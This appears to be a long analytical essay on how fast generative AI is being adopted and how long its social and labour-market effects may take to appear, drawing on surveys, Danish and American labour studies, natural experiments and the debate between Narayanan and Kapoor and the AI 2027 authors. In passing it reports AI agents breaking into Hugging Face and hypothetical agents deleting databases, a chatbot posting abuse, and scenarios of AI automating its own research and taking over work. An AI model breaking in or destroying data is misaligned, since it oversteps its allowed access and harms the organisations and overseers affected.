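The best series on users comes from a quarterly survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* shows that the share using generative AI for any purpose rose from 44.6 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Their companion series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, shows that the share of employed people using it for their jobs rose from 33.3 to 45.2 percent.

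A logistic curve through the first and last adoption figures, with a ceiling of 100 percent, has a growth rate of about 0.40 a year for all uses of AI and 0.29 for work. The rate for electricity on American farms was about 0.21. Extended backwards, the curve for all uses puts 10 percent adoption in the summer of 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT was released. Adoption must therefore have risen quickly at first and then slowed, as we would expect if nearly everyone got access on the same day. The logistic curve therefore describes the early years poorly, and perhaps the later ones too.

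*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, a talk published by the newsletter How to Think About Technology (2026), describes the adoption of generative AI as ordinary, "boring even". On this view, a few early adopters show what a tool can do, and most people take it up slowly, once its usefulness is obvious. The steady growth since 2024 fits this account better than the initial rush does.

Most users still use AI for only a small part of their work. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports, from the same survey, that 39.2 percent of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the previous week in the second quarter of 2026, up from 28.2 percent in the third quarter of 2024. Over the same period, the share of all working hours in which workers used it rose from 4.1 percent to only 6.3 percent, and the share of working hours it saved rose from 1.6 percent to 2.2 percent.

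Workers estimated these savings themselves. In a survey by the research group Epoch AI, about one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before. AI saved time on 37 percent of the tasks where it did part of the work and 53 percent of those where it did most or all of it. Workers may hand over the tasks that AI does well, so the difference doesn't mean that delegating more would save more time.

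Surveys disagree about how many people use AI every day. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of American adults use chatbots and about a quarter use them daily. *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled in six months* (Edelman) reports that the share of adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8 percent in March 2026 to 19 percent in August. Gallup's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp) found that 52 percent of workers used AI in their jobs in the second quarter of 2026, 30 percent at least a few times a week and 15 percent daily. But NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) put daily use at work higher, at 23 percent, as early as November 2025.

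Surveys disagree partly because their questions differ. Before 2026 Pew asked whether people had *ever* used a chatbot, which makes the rise in its figures since 2024 harder to interpret. Epoch AI changed its wording in October 2026, and its *Polling on AI usage* (2026) explains that the new scale stops at "5 or more days", so it can't be used to extend Edelman's six-day series. Forecasters should trust changes within one unchanged survey more than levels, and should avoid any threshold that only one pollster measures.

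Official figures for AI use by firms can depend heavily on the wording of the question. Esposito and Zhang report that 3.7 percent of American businesses with employees used AI to produce goods or services in September 2023, and 10 percent in October 2025. In November 2025 the Census Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026), and the share was 17 percent. Joining the two series would therefore show a misleading seven-point jump in one month. By October 2026 the share on the new question was 24 percent.

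Large firms are more likely to use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18 percent of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, and that those firms employed 32 percent of workers. This helps explain why 47 percent of employees in Kemp's survey said their organisation had adopted AI, when only about a fifth of firms said so.

Firms have predicted their own AI adoption fairly well over short periods. According to the Federal Reserve, about 9 percent of firms planned at the start of 2025 to be using AI within six months, and adoption was roughly at that level by the end of June. The following winter, firms expected adoption to reach 22 percent within six months. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) shows usage between 17 and 20 percent up to early May, so adoption may reach 22 percent a few months later than firms expected.

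### Access came before the capacity

Engineers had to build railways and electric grids before anyone could use them. Most internet users got access to AI at once, in November 2022, because the phones, cables and masts were already there. AI companies are still building the data centres that run the models.

Epoch AI estimates that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. It also estimates that the world's total AI computing capacity tripled in 2025. By January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, the total exceeded that of 15 million Nvidia H100 chips and needed over 10 gigawatts of electricity, about twice as much as New York City uses. The size of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

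A quantity that triples steadily over a year doubles in ln 2 / ln 3 = 0.63 years, or between seven and eight months. Half of the AI computing power in place at the end of 2025 was therefore less than eight months old, which gives the date of about May 2025 in the table. By this measure, the rollout was at an earlier stage than the number of users suggests.

Limited computing capacity restricts how much each person can use AI more than whether they can use it at all. AI users in 2026 resemble the connected households in rural Rwanda, which used little power, except that American workers' use of AI is still rising. Social effects that need only occasional use, such as students asking a chatbot for homework answers, could have begun in 2022. Effects that depend on AI doing a large share of people's work could hardly have begun by 2026, so measuring their lag from ChatGPT's release would overstate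 the delay.

### Pay and hours in Denmark

Because nearly everyone got access to ChatGPT at once, economists cannot compare workers with and without access, as they did for farms. Some have instead compared people who adopted chatbots with people who did not, and others have compared occupations by *exposure*, an estimate of how many of a job's tasks a language model could affect. Eloundou and colleagues, cited by Esposito and Zhang, estimated that language models could affect at least 10 percent of tasks for about 80 percent of American workers, and at least half of tasks for about 19 percent.

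Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked large surveys of chatbot use in Denmark to administrative records of earnings and hours, and used difference-in-differences to estimate the effect of adoption. Two years on, they found no effect on earnings or hours, and could rule out effects larger than 2 percent. The result was the same for heavy users, early adopters and people at the start of their careers. They did find that adopters changed tasks and occupations, and that workplaces created new roles related to AI.

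The American figures on saved time help show how strict a 2 percent limit is. If weekly users account for all the time that AI saves, and work average hours, they save about 2.2 / 0.392 = 5.6 percent of their own hours. Assuming Danish users save as much, Humlum and Vestergaard would have detected it if more than about a third of that time had turned into higher pay or shorter hours. Most of it must then have gone into extra output, other tasks or breaks, unless workers overestimate what they save.

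Adoption was voluntary, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumption of parallel trends. Two years of data also provide little evidence about later effects. Humlum makes the same point, saying the changes "have not yet surfaced in workers' paychecks".

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most widely cited evidence of an effect on employment uses the second approach. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) analysed American records from the payroll processor ADP. After ChatGPT's release, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 16 percent relative to other jobs. The decline was concentrated in occupations where AI tends to do tasks itself, and was weaker where it helps people do them.

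In an August 2026 update, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap had kept widening through the middle of the year. By then employment in these jobs was 19 percent below where it would have been had it kept pace. They still saw no widespread job losses, and they describe their results as early indicators rather than causal estimates. Revelio Labs, a company that tracks workers' online profiles, copied the design and found a similar gap of 20 percent by August 2026, according to Esposito and Zhang.

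Three other results weaken the case that AI caused the gap:

- The paper *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) disputes the starting date. A decline that began before November 2022 cannot be wholly due to ChatGPT. American payrolls in computer systems design, a highly exposed industry, peaked in late 2022, when interest rates were also rising steeply.
- *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a monthly household survey to measure how often people aged 22 to 25 moved from not working into the most exposed jobs. About 2.7 percent did so each month, and compared with people aged 30 to 49 the rate had barely changed. But the standard error was 0.4 points, so a drop of a quarter could have gone undetected.
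- *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reviews several studies that found little, including one by Chandar, a co-author of the payroll study. Chandar found no systematic difference in employment between more and less exposed occupations in the household survey.

The gap in the payroll data is probably real, because a second data source shows one of about the same size, but its cause is less certain. If AI did cause it, the onset lag was under three years from the launch of ChatGPT. That would be short for an effect on employment, but not surprising, since a firm can stop hiring graduates sooner than it can reorganise its work. An AI effect would also fit the English and American evidence that young people respond first to a new technology.

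### Why job losses would be recorded first

Esposito and Zhang looked for the same effect in job flows across 72 American industries from the end of 2022 to the first quarter of 2026, using official figures on jobs gained and lost at each establishment. Establishments already operating in late 2022 lost jobs equal to 13.6 percent of 2019 employment, no faster than in the years before, and new establishments added more jobs than these lost. Industries one standard deviation more exposed to language models than average lost 1.1 percentage points more, with a standard error of 1.9, so there is no clear link between exposure and job losses. Exposure made no detectable difference to job gains at new establishments either.

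One argument is that if AI affects employment, job losses will appear in the statistics before job gains. A software company that uses AI to answer support requests already has customers, a queue of requests and a standard for a good answer, so it can cut the human time per answer soon after it gets the tool working. Someone who uses AI to write a new product may finish the programming in days, but still has to find out whether anyone wants the product, make it reliable and win customers. Founders often do this work unpaid, so it doesn't appear in payroll records until they hire someone.

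Data from the computing era offer some support for the proposed sequence. Between 1982 and 1998, new American firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms lost nearly a million. By 1998, firms founded in 1978 or later held 42 percent of all payroll jobs. In industries more exposed to automation, existing firms had already fallen behind by 1982, and new firms seemed to make up part of the loss later. The early loss is clear in the data, but the estimated later gain is smaller than its standard error, so the second half of the sequence is still a hypothesis.

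Esposito and Zhang also built a model in which AI makes computing 50 percent more efficient and cuts the effort of starting a project by a quarter. If the improvement arrives overnight, paid hours fall by 4.6 percent at once and take about three years to recover. If it spreads over seven years, hours dip by only 0.23 percent in the fourth year and recover by the seventh. American payrolls show no sudden drop of 4.6 percent, which rules out the first case, but the data can't distinguish the second from no effect, as Esposito and Zhang acknowledge.

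Late records would distort the payroll figures further. If new work takes one to three years on average to enter them, the true dip of 0.23 percent would look like a dip of 0.6 to 1.0 percent, and the recovery would appear in about year eight to twelve instead of year seven.

This is a useful warning about measured lags, but Esposito and Zhang chose the size and speed of the improvement themselves, so the model can illustrate the mechanism but not measure its size. Both work for micro1, a company that recruits people to help train AI models, so they have an interest in concluding that AI creates work.

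There is some early evidence that AI is creating work outside payrolls. Two studies cited by Esposito and Zhang, one by Marchesi and Tang and the other by Bena, Bian and Giannetti, found that people started 10 to 20 percent more firms in industries where AI could help most with starting one. The number of American businesses without employees grew by 1.56 million in 2024, while private payrolls grew by 0.89 million jobs. Most of those businesses are part-time, and the count does not show whether AI played a part in their growth. In another Epoch AI survey, 27 percent of employed people who use AI at work said it had replaced some of their tasks, and 21 percent said it had created new ones.

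### Natural experiments

A few places and websites gained or lost access to AI tools at different times, which makes them the closest parallel to the staggered rollouts of the railways and the electricity grid.

The Italian government banned ChatGPT on 31 March 2023 over data privacy, and OpenAI cut off users in Italy for about four weeks. *Beyond Code* (2025) compares software developers in Italy with those in France or Portugal when the ban began and when it ended. The timing had nothing to do with Italian programmers, which makes it easier to attribute changes in their work to ChatGPT. But a month is too short to show most social effects. Taking a tool away from people who know it is also different from introducing it, because they may remember what they learned or find a way round the block.

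The petition website Change.org gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool eleven weeks before users in Australia. According to *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025), AI wrote more than half of the petitions started in the first three countries during those weeks. The tool changed the petitions but not how they fared. This is the clearest case here of a short adoption lag, and it shows that fast adoption need not bring a fast second-order effect. Australians could still use ChatGPT, so the study measures the effect of adding a convenient button to a site.

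Communities on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, banned AI-written answers on different dates. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (2026) used the Callaway and Sant'Anna method and found no significant effect across all communities and mixed effects in those outside science and technology. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) applied the same method to the week in which each news site first blocked AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect pages from the web. Publishers chose their own dates, and those already losing readers may have blocked sooner, so the event study's estimates for the weeks before the block are especially important.

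In schools, researchers can run proper experiments by deciding at random which students get the tool. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students studied with or without permission to use AI, took a short test, and returned about a week later for a longer test and an essay without AI. Students can finish an exercise with a chatbot and remember little of it, so the later session can show whether a difference in learning lasts once the tool is gone. It can't show the effects of using AI for ten years, which are closer to what people worry about.

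The gap in access between groups lasted four weeks in Italy and eleven weeks on Change.org, so neither case could be used to identify a longer lag. Measuring a longer lag would require a longer delay between groups. For example, an education ministry that could not afford AI tutors for every school at once could introduce them to schools in random order over five years, and economists could then follow the pupils into work.

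### Opinions, reported harms and data centres

Public opinion about AI is the second-order effect with the most regular data so far. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that 27 percent of American workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. Pew found that more adults expect AI to affect them negatively than positively. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) found that young adults are the most likely to expect harm to themselves and to society, though NORC found that they are also more likely to use AI.

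Trust in AI output is also low. In a June 2025 Census Bureau survey, 35 percent of Americans lived in households that used AI to find information, but only 14 percent of people trusted that information, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026).

These are national figures without a comparison group, so they can't show what caused the opinions. Workers may have reacted to their own experience, to news of layoffs or to AI companies' warnings.

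Estimating a time lag from reports of harm is even harder. *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (Lambert, 2026), an essay by a writer on AI, describes a public that has heard of friends of friends addicted to chatbots and of the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Such cases show that a harm can happen, but they provide little evidence of how often it does or whether AI caused it.

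Suppose one teenager in 10,000 is admitted to hospital for self-harm each year for reasons unrelated to AI. Among ten million teenagers who talk to a companion chatbot, about 1,000 would be admitted each year even if the chatbots were harmless. Some of them would have worrying chatbot conversations on their phones. To measure an effect on minors, researchers would need the rate among similar teenagers who don't use the chatbot, or the change in the rate when a company closes its service to minors. The first lawsuit or news story would show only when a case was first reported, which depends partly on when journalists started to look.

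Lambert also thinks data centres have become a central political issue because the buildout coincided with an existing backlash against large technology companies. Opposition to them may be the easiest of AI's political effects to put a date on, because companies build data centres in particular places at particular times. Researchers could compare votes or local protests in places that have a data centre with those in places that get one later. They would have to count from when a company announces its plan, since residents can object long before the building opens, and allow for companies choosing sites with cheap land and power. Even then, they would be measuring the effect of living near a data centre, which people can feel strongly about without using AI.

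## Where the comparison with AI fails

Past lags can help estimate when AI's social effects will appear only if some of the same causes are at work, and several clearly are not. People with internet access can use a chatbot without waiting for new infrastructure to reach their area, and the company that runs the chatbot can change it for every user overnight.

### The wires are already there

AI reaches people through phones and cables they already had, so it did not have to wait for years of construction, as electricity did on American farms. Lags counted from an earlier technology's invention or first sale therefore overestimate the delay for AI.

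An existing network removes only the delay between a product's launch and people's access to it, not the lags that follow access. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate four stages, each with its own speed limit: invention (new methods), innovation (products), adoption (one person or firm deciding to use a product) and diffusion (the wider spread, which may require new workplaces, laws and norms).

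*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) reports that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months but apparently had only 200 million a year later. It also reports that nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users chose them on any given day.

Narayanan and Kapoor also point out in the guide that slow access used to give people time to learn. Someone who went online in the 1990s had often tried the internet at work or at a friend's house first, and then used it little because it was slow and expensive. AI users get each new ability at once and have to decide immediately whether to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor think immediate access makes diffusion slightly faster and makes it *feel* much faster. If so, opinions about AI may form sooner after launch than opinions about the internet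 did, while changes that depend on skilled use may take about as long as before.

### No unconnected towns

The best-measured effects of railways and farm electricity were on where people lived. Those effects mostly have no counterpart with AI. It reaches every town on the same day, so no town gains by getting it first. The lags of up to 15 years for Swedish railway towns and 30 to 40 years for American counties with early power are therefore not even rough guides to AI.

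AI use is still unequal, though. Large firms have adopted it more than small ones, and some towns depend on jobs that AI can do. Displacement could occur between firms, occupations and age groups rather than between towns, and it could happen faster, because a firm can lose a customer to a rival without anyone moving house. If a town's main employer were a call centre, people might leave after AI replaced its jobs. The railway studies would then be relevant again, but the lag would have to be measured from the job losses rather than from AI's rollout.

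### A product that changes while people adapt to it

Unlike electric current, AI keeps changing, and a user in 2026 has a far more capable product than a user had in 2022. This could shorten the lag for late adopters. Britain copied a finished technology when it electrified its factories, and the Italian municipalities that got broadband late seem to have avoided the fall in voter turnout.

Frequent AI releases could also lengthen the lags, because an organisation may have to redo its work. Suppose a department needs two years to reorganise around an AI system and completes half the work each year. If each yearly release makes a third of the finished work obsolete, the department needs almost three years. If each release makes half of it obsolete, the department is 50, 75 and then 88 percent finished just before successive releases, and never finishes. How much becomes obsolete depends on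 what people have built. A new model can make custom software useless, but a habit of checking the output should survive.

A few suppliers can also change the product for everyone in a day. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it included a switch that sent suitable questions to a thinking model automatically. Use of thinking models rose sharply, and hundreds of millions of people didn't have to learn anything new. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, gives a more harmful example. An untested update to Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, led it to post abuse for hours under the name "MechaHitler". The company took it down and then brought it back, and millions of people kept using it to check facts.

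A release can cut the onset lag to days for effects that come directly from a chatbot's behaviour, such as what it tells a lonely teenager. The exposure can end just as abruptly. Past lag profiles are of little use here because they rely on a connected place staying connected to roughly the same thing. A release does much less to speed up effects that depend on contracts, job descriptions or professional rules, which people still have to rewrite.

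### Systems that act without waiting for people

Second-order effects appear only after people adjust to a technology, but AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, can cause harm before anyone has adjusted. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), the main advocates of slow diffusion, accept this. They write in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed that AI would change the labour market slowly but thought its risks could grow quickly.

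OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 although no institution had reorganised around them. Past lags can't help predict when events like this will happen. They may help predict how long the response will take, since lawsuits and new rules still need people. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, four months after the break-in. Ogburn estimated that the legal response to industrial accidents lagged by half a century, although a lawsuit under existing law is much easier than a new system of compensation.

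Organisations limit what AI agents are allowed to do, partly according to how reliable the agents are. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a proposal by Kapoor, Narayanan and others to measure reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. An agent that is right on average but occasionally deletes a database will spread more slowly than its average score suggests.

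### Reactions that come before the effects

Factories injured workers for decades before American states replaced the old legal remedies, but governments and courts have responded to AI much earlier in its rollout. Italy blocked ChatGPT four months after its launch. A federal judge in Texas requires lawyers to certify that they have checked any text drafted by AI. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026 after several entered a construction closure, *Fortune* reported. Waymo's own analysis, though, had found that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) cites resistance to self-driving cars and bans on AI legal advice as cases where protecting existing arrangements hinders progress.

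Early reactions to AI lengthen some lags and shorten others. They delay the use of AI in regulated work, and therefore any consequences of that use. But political effects can come before use, since a person can vote against driverless cars without having ridden in one. Unions in Sweden spread along a railway network that was already forty years old, whereas today's unions can bargain over an AI system before an employer installs it.

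Lambert thinks society has more inertia now than in earlier periods of rapid change, and that AI has given people few tangible new goods to make up for the disruption. If so, lags in adoption will be longer than the historical record implies. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) proposes that AI resembles past technologies if labour markets, schools and the law adapt to it within years, but not if it overwhelms them within months. An early ban that soon ends, like Italy's, should not count as adaptation.

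### Whether AI can do the reorganising

AI can write the software, manuals and training material that a firm needs to use it, whereas a dynamo could not redesign a factory. If this kind of complementary work caused much of the delay with earlier technologies, AI could shorten its own delay.

Elsie Peng estimates that each dollar of computer hardware comes with at least 1.70 dollars of other investment, about two-thirds of it in software and databases. If AI made that software and data work 80 percent cheaper, the 1.70 dollars would fall to about 0.80. Even if AI made it free, 0.57 dollars would remain for things AI cannot do, like retraining and reorganisation.

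AI may also add work, because people have to check its output. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, calls this the "verification tax". A spreadsheet does not make up its sums, but a language model can produce a plausible legal citation to a case that never existed, so whoever is responsible for the result has to check it. The net gain is the time saved on drafting minus the time spent checking.

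Frey compares two experiments. In one, an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer support workers, whose answers were standard and easy to judge, by about 14 percent. In the other, experienced programmers working on their own projects took about 19 percent longer with AI tools, and spent much of the extra time prompting, waiting and correcting. The programmers used tools from early 2025, which are far weaker than those of late 2026, so the second figure is out of date. AI probably still helps more with work that is easy to check, so lags should shorten more there.

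### Two views of how fast AI will spread

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people, organisations and institutions limit how quickly technology spreads, and that better AI does not remove this limit. Their evidence includes a list of about fifty uses of software to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still rely on decades-old statistical techniques. Newer methods are harder to test and can fail badly. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice, partly because it used antibiotic prescriptions as a clue, which doctors write when they already suspect sepsis.

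They also argue that products improve through use in the real world, which takes time. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because engineers could not let unsafe cars practise on public roads at scale.

The AI Futures Project thinks this evidence comes from the most cautious users. The group wrote *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon surpasses people at nearly everything. A hospital needed meetings, a contract and training sessions to install a sepsis tool, but a doctor can just type a question into ChatGPT. The group cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. It also doubts that hours of use measure importance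 well, since people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey that found 12 percent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. Most of the other uses were routine, such as transcribing notes. The surveys that found 76 and 12 percent evidently measured different things. Neither measured whether a doctor's private use changes how the hospital works, which is what matters for a forecast.

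A more general argument for speed draws on the researcher Tom Davidson's model of AI "takeoff", which he measures as the time between AI that could automate 20 percent of economic tasks and AI that could automate all of them. In the model, larger training runs let AI do a larger share of tasks. Investors notice and spend more, AI takes over more of the work of improving AI, and progress accelerates until AI can do every task. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* gives about a 70 percent chance that takeoff lasts less than three years, under one assumption about how much computing is needed. Davidson says in 80,000 Hours' *Tom Davidson on how quickly AI could transform the world* that by the time AI can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks in the economy, it may already do 40 or 50 percent of the tasks in AI research.

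Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* stresses that "can automate" in Davidson's model means only that AI is clever enough in principle. Davidson says that impact depends much more on bottlenecks and deployment decisions, so the model alone does not contradict Narayanan and Kapoor.

Rapid progress in AI shortens the lag between invention and social change only if more capable AI is easier to adopt. Suppose one level of AI arrives in 2027 and a much higher one in 2030. If organisations take fifteen years to absorb either, the effects come in 2042 and 2045. If they need only thirteen years for the better system, the effects come in 2042 and 2043, closer together than the inventions were. If they need only five, the better system has its effects in 2035 and replaces the earlier one before that one has any. If more capable AI is easier to adopt, any lag measured on older technology,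 including early chatbots, is an upper limit on the lag for later AI.

This is most likely to start at AI companies, which are expert users, face few regulatory barriers and are improving their own product. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better technical design cannot remove obstacles outside the system, such as missing real-world data. According to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, the main difference is that superintelligence in *AI 2027* emerges largely inside a laboratory, whereas for Narayanan and Kapoor each advance depends partly on people using the last one. The AI Futures Project answers that the need for data is not fixed, because teenagers learn to drive in a few months and future AI might also learn from far fewer examples.

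Both sides treat the automation of AI research as important evidence, and that automation is advancing quickly. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers clearly rejected papers that leading agents wrote with little guidance. But in October 2026 Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* found that Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 experts when designing experiments for open-ended AI research tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI comes to improve itself. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) writes that their framework holds "unless and until" that happens, but that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

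In surveys, the typical AI researcher does not expect machines to take over human work soon after they become able to do it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports a median forecast of 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, 69 years later. These forecasts are poor evidence of how long the gap will be, because it was 104 years in the previous year's survey and answers shifted by ten to fifteen years with the wording of the questions.

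### What each side expects by 2030

The two groups agree about most of the years before 2030. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predicted that the world in early 2029 would probably look much as it did when they wrote, with people still doing most jobs. They also thought AI might match experts on nearly all existing tests by 2027 or 2028 but still sometimes fail to book a flight in 2029. They disagree about "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, but faster and cheaper.

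| Question | Narayanan and Kapoor | AI 2027 authors |
|---|---|---|
| Will strong AGI exist by 2030? | No, and not soon afterwards | Possibly. Three authors' median dates were 2030, 2033 and 2035 |
| What happens once AI automates AI research? | Real-world data and testing still limit progress | AI improves very rapidly |
| How does AI spread through the economy? | Gradually, industry by industry, over decades | Gradually until strong AGI, then very fast |
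| What work is left for people? | Many jobs for at least fifty years, more of them spent controlling AI | Little, once strong AGI is in use |

AI became far more capable between late 2024 and mid-2026, yet the share of American working hours in which people used it rose only from 4.1 to 6.3 percent. That favours Narayanan and Kapoor so far, although the figures end before the latest models were released. If the share keeps following a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent, it will reach about 16 percent in mid-2030. To reach 50 percent by then, the curve's growth rate would have to be about 2.6 times as high from now on. Neither side has predicted a number, but a result near 16 percent would fit the view that AI spreads slowly, and one near 50 percent would be strong evidence that better AI speeds up its own adoption. A result in between would be hard to interpret, and strong AGI might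 only have come later than the earliest date in AI 2027.

AI progress has also been slower than *AI 2027* forecast. According to a reader's comment on Second Thoughts, the forecasters found that progress was about 65 percent as fast as they had predicted, and that AI had boosted AI research by only 17 percent as much as they had expected by then. The comment is undated and second-hand, so it deserves little weight compared with direct tests such as *TasteVal*.

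Even if AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, its effects could be unlike any that electricity had, so slow diffusion would not by itself make the effects of past technologies a good guide to those of AI. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor make good points about the speed of diffusion, but argues that AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology.

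### Whether a technology has a clock

A deeper objection is that the lag depends on how long people take to decide what to do with a technology, not on the technology itself. Narayanan and Kapoor reject *technological determinism*, the view that technology drives social change on its own. They call their position a prescription as well as a prediction, so the "decades" they predict are not inevitable. Kapoor and colleagues say that finding a bottleneck should be the start of the analysis. On this view a lag is partly a policy choice. For example, if clinical trials delay new medicines, governments can ask whether testing could be faster.

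The historical record supports the objection. Electricity was followed by more births in Iranian villages and fewer in Indonesia. 3G lowered approval of most governments but raised it in the least corrupt countries. If choices and circumstances can reverse the direction of an effect, they can also change its timing. Diane Coyle, in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026), writes that a monk copying manuscripts in 1450 might have foreseen that printing would end his trade, but printing also contributed to a century of religious wars, the Scientific Revolution and mass literacy. Coyle argues that value comes from meeting human needs, which a list of a technology's abilities does not reveal.

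Forecasts made so far suggest that AI's social effects are harder to predict than its technical progress. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published an essay about what 2026 would look like. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions "eerily accurate", but Kokotajlo has conceded that he mostly got the direction of social effects wrong. AI companions surprised most observers, and the AI manipulation of elections that many had expected had not materialised by 2025.

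A forecast can also change the outcome. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that disputes about AI's future are largely disagreements about how history works, and that believing in an inevitable transformation pressures people to get there first. It quotes the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal output and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Forecasting a long lag could instead slow change, if officials who expect it to take thirty years put off reforms that would have taken twenty. *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026) objects to the label "normal" partly as rhetoric.

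Farrell and Shalizi, in an article quoted in beSpacific's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), criticise the habit of assuming that AGI will dissolve human institutions. According to Kapoor and colleagues, many heads of AI companies and some of their strongest critics share this habit, assuming that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle.

If the objection is right, past lags are still useful in three ways. First, some steps take a minimum time whatever people choose. A pregnancy takes nine months and a school career more than a decade. Second, some lags show how long a change took once somebody had decided on it. Swedish school inspectors, for instance, needed at most seven years. Third, when millions of people choose separately, their choices can be regular enough to forecast, unlike an effect that depends on one comedian founding a party. Railways raised population in Sweden, England,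 Prussia and Denmark, though by different amounts, without anyone planning it.

### Which lags carry over

The comparison with AI is weakest for lags caused by building a network or by places being connected to it at different times, and strongest for lags that depended on how quickly people adapted rather than on the technology.

| Possible effect of AI | Closest past case | Fit | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
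| Young people train for different jobs, and the workforce changes as they replace older workers | American women's employment after electrification | Good | Most people still train when young |
| Fewer experienced professionals, because firms hire fewer beginners | None measured | Good, for the minimum lag | Experience still takes years |
| Smaller or larger completed families | Appliances, iPhone | Good, for the minimum lag | The women have to reach their mid-forties |
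| New parties, schools or unions | Five Star Movement, Danish folk high schools | Fair for the order of events, poor for the length | They depend on founders and on existing organisations |
| Lower or higher trust in government | 3G | Fair | Opinions can still change quickly, but companies choose what a chatbot says |
| Users' mental health | Facebook at colleges | Poor | Companies can change the product for everyone at once |
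| People moving to better-connected places | Swedish towns, American counties | Poor | Nearly all places got access together |
| Damage by agents acting on their own | None | None | Nobody has to adjust first |

Generational replacement took decades in the past partly because older workers could stay in their old jobs. If AI removed those jobs, older workers could not stay until retirement, and the change would happen as fast as employers made it. If AI tutors made retraining much cheaper, older workers might also change occupation voluntarily, which few did after electrification.

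The supply of experienced professionals is harder to speed up. Frey warns that firms that hire fewer junior lawyers and analysts will lose the expertise they need to check AI's work. Suppose careers last forty years, every age group is the same size, and firms halve their hiring of beginners from 2026. The number of people with at least ten years' experience would not fall until 2036. It would be down by a sixth by 2046 and by half by 2066. So a full supply of experienced staff in the early 2030s would not mean the cut was harmless.

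## Writing the forecast and checking it

A forecaster who has worked out which past lags apply to AI still has to turn them into a number and a date. Before calculating anything, the forecaster has to word the prediction so that it could be shown to be wrong. "AI will erode trust" is too vague because it names no date, place or measure. A testable version is "By 2030, confidence in national governments will have fallen further in regions where chatbot use rose faster", as long as pollsters keep asking about confidence in government.

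The procedure has six steps:

1. Name one outcome that somebody already measures, and say which people, which date and which comparison will settle the forecast.
2. Choose the start point (access, adoption or a level of use), preferably the one that the past studies used.
3. Take a lag profile from the reference class.
4. Stretch, shorten or scale the profile for each difference between AI and the past cases, and write down the reason.
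5. Combine the profile with the adoption curve to get the effect at each date.
6. Report a range, along with the chance that the whole comparison is wrong.

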